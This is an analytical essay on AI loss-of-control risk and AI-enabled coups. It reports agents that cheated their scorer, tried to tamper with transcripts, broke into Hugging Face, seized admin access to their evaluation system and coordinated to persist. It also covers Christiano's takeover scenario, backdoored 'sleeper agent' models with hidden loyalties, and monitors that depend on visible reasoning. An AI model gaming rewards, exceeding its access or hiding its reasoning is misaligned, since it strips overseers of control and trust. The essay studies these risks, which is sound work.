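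Rao doesn't think the sceptics have explained everything either, because the agents' use of ordinary security flaws doesn't make their cooperation ordinary. He distinguishes between inventing a new ultimate goal, which nobody has shown the agents did, and making their own plans, which they clearly did. They also organised themselves to some extent. The distinction is useful because a system can be dangerous without a new ultimate goal, as these agents were when they attacked a real company to get a better test score.

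### How much of the route agents have travelled

A loss-of-control incident could become a catastrophe if an AI system acquired an aim that nobody intended, acted on it outside the company, survived attempts to stop it (perhaps by resisting shutdown), and did irreversible harm. AI agents in 2026 did some of these things.

| Step | Seen by late 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An unintended aim | Yes | Agents tried to defeat the scorer instead of doing the task |
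| Harmful action outside the company | Yes | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Persistence | Partly | Agents built a new message board the day OpenAI finished its repairs |
| Irreversible harm on a large scale | No | Limited data theft, no known deaths |
| Resistance to shutdown | None reported at Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the runs and mentions no resistance |

The agents showed only limited persistence. They left themselves a way to return to the application on Modal, but newly launched agents built the second message board, so no single agent had survived OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI's account doesn't mention an agent copying a model's weights to outside computers, which would have let the model keep running after OpenAI switched it off. The agents also depended on OpenAI to pay for their computing, and their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on July 12.

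The last two rows show the largest gaps, but a catastrophe might not require both. Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. An agent that did catastrophic damage in that time wouldn't need to resist shutdown. However, Hugging Face's servers don't control a power grid or a supply of pathogens.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but in every observed case the stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. This is fortunate for now, since OpenAI's new monitoring relies heavily on that reasoning. A future model that left its plans out of its written reasoning would be a serious warning.

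### Christiano's case for a takeover

Paul Christiano thinks the remaining steps could follow soon. He set out his reasons in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9–11 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but he was speaking only for himself. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that trying to stop them would be as useless as one person trying to stop the US military. This needn't involve human extinction, but he thinks many people would probably die.

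Paul Christiano argues that when training rewards high scores and a task is hard enough, the best way for an AI to get a high score may be to take control of whatever awards it. He thinks the July agents went a long way in this direction. They cheated, tried to hide the cheating, attacked another company, and gained administrator access to the system that ran their evaluation. He told BetaKit that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms" (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*).

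According to Christiano and Wiblin, the two main escalations missing were a view of humans as obstacles and an ambition to take over completely. A more capable system might come to see humans as obstacles because people can discover its cheating, cancel its score and retrain it. It would then have a reason to reduce their ability to interfere.

El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports how Christiano thinks harm that begins inside a developer could grow. A system might take control of its developer, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each success making the next one easier. It would benefit if people were distracted or if someone had already hacked the tools they relied on. Christiano also expects such systems to have advantages in persuasion, robotics and new weapons. By the time people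 understood the danger, shutting the system down might mean shutting down things they couldn't do without.

According to the newspaper, he also said that the July agents began giving themselves high scores after taking over part of OpenAI's system. OpenAI emphasises in its account that the agents gained nothing from their efforts. If he is right, the agents came closer to his scenario than OpenAI's summary suggests.

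Christiano sees the risk as urgent because he expects AI to improve quickly once it does more of the research on itself. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes some of his evidence. On a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share AI completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He also said that AI made more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. His probability that AI progress will keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two thirds in two months, though he has low confidence in the data.

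Christiano says nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events for estimating the risk. His figures are therefore opinions, and they have risen quickly. In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By November his one-year figure was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%.

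Much of the 10% one-year risk seems to depend on very rapid progress. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If nearly all of the one-year risk comes from that possibility, his estimates imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives. Someone who accepted that 30% but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 3% would estimate the total risk at about 1%.

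### Doubts about the remaining steps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was considerably less alarming. It concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control that people would have no clear way to reverse, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The report predates the summer's incidents, so its assessment of what agents can do is out of date. But those incidents didn't meet its definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control.

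Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, doubts that a very capable system could kill nearly everyone. Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios treat the physical world like a computer to hack or a chessboard on which the cleverer player always wins. Building factories and moving materials takes time, and a worldwide attack would be hard to prepare without anyone noticing. AI systems also need electricity, chips and repairs, which people currently provide.

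This is a good objection to a sudden extinction in 2030 but a weaker one to Christiano's scenario. A system that had taken over a company or government could order people to run the factories, as human rulers do, without first replacing the workforce. Kaveh's argument still matters because a system that depends on people's cooperation gives them more chances to notice what is happening and refuse.

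Mowshowitz largely shares Christiano's concern, but he thinks many readers will stop agreeing at the claim that an incident could escalate. He lists several ways an incident could end better. The system might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or decide that a takeover was too risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

The Hugging Face case offers some evidence on the first of these endings. The agents did not stop when they had the right answers, because they treated the reward as uncertain. A more capable system might be better at recognizing success and stop sooner. But if it could never be sure that people wouldn't take the reward away, it would have a lasting reason to seek more control.

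Christiano's position also gives people some reason to wonder about his motives. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but thought it would be cynical to leave it at that. The suspicion isn't very persuasive here, because Christiano is criticising the industry that includes the company he helps oversee, and anyone can check most of the events he describes against OpenAI's own report.

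### Evidence that would separate the readings

Researchers could test some of these disagreements by rerunning the same model in a truly isolated copy of the July environment. If it rarely tried to escape when every task had a solution, impossible tasks would be a large part of the cause. If it kept trying to escape during easy tasks, the alignment problem would look much broader. Researchers could also compare versions of the model from before and after the training runs in which OpenAI saw cheating increase.

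Rao proposes an experiment in which researchers replace an agent's statements about peers and permission with something empty, such as "working on it," and keep everything else the same. If the agents still behaved the same way, the dramatic words would have little effect. If their coordination collapsed, the words would be part of what caused the agents to coordinate, whether or not the agents felt anything.

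If negligence caused the escapes, agents should stop escaping from companies that apply known security measures properly. Escapes that happened after OpenAI began tightening its controls are therefore more informative than the one in July. If a company isolated its agents, turned on its monitors and still lost control of them, that would be strong evidence that ordinary security isn't enough. A long period without escapes would support the security professionals' view, but only if outsiders could check the company's records.

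Christiano's argument would be much stronger if an agent hid its reasoning from human overseers, copied its own weights elsewhere or sabotaged an attempt to stop it, even if no disaster followed. It would be weaker if more capable models consistently reported the problem and stopped when given impossible tasks in realistic settings. A developer would have to run many such tests, because Hugging Face showed what a small share of its agents could start.

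Outsiders can't yet do most of this. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but the company defined the period they studied and could redact non-public information. Their scope excluded the earlier training incidents and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have, and thought the law might have to require it.

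METR wants future investigators to find out whether agents deceived people, whether separate copies colluded, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. It also wants them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

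## Power gained from AI that only a few people can use

AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still cause a catastrophe if the owner wants to take over a country. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. The group's advantage would come from having AI that other people lack, so keeping dangerous models scarce could increase this risk.

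### The people a coup needs

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got into the building, and within three hours of the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon had the authority to give orders but needed soldiers to obey them, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out.

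A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If the plot needs 500 people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could reduce the need for cooperation. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people rely on, or a few people could keep decisive capabilities to themselves.

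### Workers loyal to one leader

A president or general could replace officials and soldiers with AI that takes orders from one person. Human soldiers differ in what they are willing to do, but copies of the same model will mostly behave alike, so probably nearly all of them would obey an illegal order or nearly all would refuse it. Whether the order was carried out would then depend more on how the model was trained than on any officer's conscience.

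Slow adoption does protect against this. The leader would need AI that can do much of the work of a civil service and an army, including machines that can guard buildings and hold territory, and the state would have to put it in those jobs. If a leader has automated only a tenth of the army, the other nine tenths could still resist. But automating a few important units, such as those that guard the capital, might be enough if everyone else hesitates.

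Davidson and his colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI, and developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. A law could also require several officials to approve any change to a military system's instructions. These rules have to be in force before the systems are deployed, because a leader with an obedient automated army could ignore any rules introduced later.

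An early dispute of this kind arose in the United States in 2026, when Anthropic and the government disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic political surveillance (discussed by Mounk and the policy analyst Dean Ball). The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call a concerning example of government control over AI. A company's refusal is a weak check if the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor.

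### Loyalties hidden in a system

Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass its tests, the army or government would adopt it, and it would act for that person when an opportunity came. The person would not need to recruit any soldiers, because the copies of the model that the army had installed would help carry out the plot. If the model also helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

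Researchers have built simple versions of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model to recognise a political opportunity and act on it would be much harder than training it to respond to a date, but the experiment shows that hidden behaviour can survive the training meant to correct it.

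Auditors can find some hidden aims in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access to the model, failed. Outside auditors therefore probably need the weights and the training data, which companies rarely share.

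A company can also make tampering harder by recording every change to a model's training and requiring more than one person to approve it. Davidson and his colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI can't compromise every system. But a president with several suppliers can more easily find one that doesn't object to an illegal order.

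### Capabilities kept within a small group

A few senior people at a company or in a government could have sole use of AI that is far better than human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. Without it, they would have to hire such experts, who might refuse or ask what the work was for. To gain power this way, they would need a lead in AI that lasts long enough to exploit, a great deal of computing power, and some way to turn the AI's work into control over other people. They would not need AI to be more widely adopted, as they would for an automated army.

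The company's safeguards might not stop them either, because staff can sometimes use versions of a model that don't refuse requests. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse by their own staff and leaders, and to share their best systems with several other parties.

*AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how a few people could control an entire AI workforce. A fictional company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human thinking speed, roughly equal to the thinking time of 15 million people. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI stays obedient and a small committee of company leaders and government officials directs it. The 15 million figure exaggerates what such a workforce could achieve, because many copies would be waiting for the same computers or experiments. Even so, no government has ever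 had a staff that large answering to a single committee and never talking to journalists.

Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, since people planning a coup want AI that obeys them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks an attempted coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily have people supervise it at the same time.

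### What companies already keep to themselves

The clearest sign that a company can have much more capable AI than the public comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous, nearly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

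The Navier–Stokes work had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. By contrast, nearly every October result came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Anyone who controls a model like this can put it to work on hundreds of problems at once.

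Outsiders can't confirm all of this. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That is still a large body of checkable work from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. The results don't show that the model was equally far ahead at hacking or strategy, and the publication of 722 manuscripts suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide its lead.

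A developer can also end up with sole access to a model by withholding it for safety reasons. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI alone had the model for a time, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that doesn't reliably stay within its limits would also be a risky tool for a coup.

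### How long a lead lasts

Publicly visible leads in AI capabilities have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of the field between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Open-weight models have followed a few months behind. If plotters needed a year with capabilities that nobody else had, AI companies' record so far suggests that the plotters' lead wouldn't last that long.

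Companies also have a strong reason to release their models. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months between its release and competitors catching up, so every week of delay shortens that period. He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred approved companies.

However, Epoch AI can count only the models it knows about, so a company that has lost the public lead could still be ahead with a model it has kept private. The commercial argument would also weaken if a model became more valuable for building its successor than for selling to customers.

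A few people may have started to gain power from AI that others can't use. Anthropic's staff use Fable and the more powerful Mythos to automate much of their research, but Fable has safeguards that stop outsiders from using it for frontier AI development, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Outsiders could buy the model without getting one of its most valuable uses. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

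If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it could go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work, which may also be the hardest to automate.

Tom Davidson studied how fast AI might improve before he turned to coups (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), and the two subjects are closely connected. Suppose two companies progress at the same speed and one is seven weeks ahead. If research at both speeds up 1.35 times, the leader's seven weeks are worth about nine weeks of progress at the old pace. If it speeds up tenfold, they are worth 70 weeks. The follower would still be seven weeks behind, but its AI would lag much further behind the leader's.

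Seventy weeks of progress might still not be decisive. Research also needs chips and time for long experiments, which more AI workers can't necessarily supply, and a company that falls behind can copy the leader's ideas or hire its staff. Past turnover among the leaders is good evidence against a lasting lead while people do most of the research, but much weaker evidence for a period when they don't.

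### Wide access and its dangers

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call concentrated power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and say this is why they emphasise resilience and decentralisation. They want governments to promote competition, including through open-weight releases, and to divide oversight among several regulators. They also oppose developers building large "AI organizations" alongside traditional ones, and would rather see AI agents join existing organisations. If this happened, Kokotajlo's workforce would be divided among thousands of employers, each with its own managers and rules.

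They are mostly concerned with inequality, surveillance and companies pursuing their ordinary interests, and they don't discuss coups at length. Wide availability would help against a coup that depends on exclusive access, but less than it might seem to, because publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the computers to run it at scale. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model may be able to run a few copies, while the developer can run hundreds of thousands.

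Other supporters of openness acknowledge more of the danger from misuse. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, agrees that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough money to compete with these companies, rather than openness at all costs. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, reports "overwhelming concern" about power at the frontier laboratories among the AI researchers, chief executives and academics at a meeting in San Francisco at the end of June.

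Wider access makes a model more dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon, but less dangerous if it could help someone seize power. Some models may be able to do both, so restricting access to them would reduce one risk while increasing the other. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing such releases cautiously while being ready to change course.

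The risk of misuse depends on how many people can use a model, while the risk of exclusive power depends on how many organisations have it. Suppose a company gives a dangerous model to 20 organisations, each with 50 vetted users. Only 1,000 people have access, compared with the 1.2 billion who use ChatGPT, so the risk of misuse grows very little. Yet any organisation that might abuse the model now faces 19 others with the same capability. Most of the protection against exclusive power could come from the first few additional organisations, long before the model reaches the public.

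For this to work, the 20 organisations have to be independent of one another and of whoever chooses them. Events in June 2026 showed that they could easily fail to be. According to press reports cited in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the Trump administration's request. *An Americanized Caste System*, a newsletter essay by eablair1, puts the number at roughly 20 companies and cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer." Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned first to a government-approved list of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

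These lists had plausible security reasons, and the government soon lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. But a president who wanted exclusive access could use the same procedure. A list that included the legislature, the courts, opposition-run states and some foreign allies would protect against this much better than a list of companies that need the president's approval.

Outside evaluators are another compromise, because they can learn what a model does without the public getting to use it. They could check for hidden loyalties, confirm which capabilities a company has, and look at what its leaders ask the model to do. They would need more freedom than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator the company can dismiss is also unlikely to stop its chief executive, so evaluators would need a legal right to stay and somebody outside the company to report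 to.

Evaluators can't entirely replace shared access. They can warn that a company has an unmatched ability to break into computers, but hospitals and small agencies still need tools to protect themselves. A short period of restricted access followed by wider release would serve both purposes, as long as someone other than the company or the president decides when the period ends.

### Capability without an army

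Narayanan and Kapoor's most basic objection to stories about all-powerful AI is that intelligence is different from power. For example, OpenAI's model may have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but OpenAI still had to persuade mathematicians to accept the proofs, and solving the problems gave the company no authority over anyone. Laws, armies and payrolls are even harder to change through intelligence alone. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

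The AI Futures Project replies that arguments over the word "intelligence" stop mattering when the difference in intelligence is large enough. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if people can debate whether he was cleverer than Einstein, and nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this. The project also expects laboratories with superintelligence to use it to overcome the obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

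The comparison with a tree shrew works only if AI gets that far ahead of people who have AI of their own. It also leaves out that Mozart depended on patrons and paying audiences, and his genius didn't let him command them. Carrying out even a brilliant plan to take over a country still requires people or machines to detain the opposition, run the broadcasters and pay the police.

The argument that intelligence isn't power is fairly reassuring about a lone engineer with a secret model and no other source of power, but much less so about people who are already powerful. The head of a large AI company has money, staff and influence over officials, but no soldiers. A president has soldiers and legal authority, but needs other people to keep cooperating. AI would be most dangerous to a democracy if it gave each of them what they lack. They could get it by making a deal with each other.
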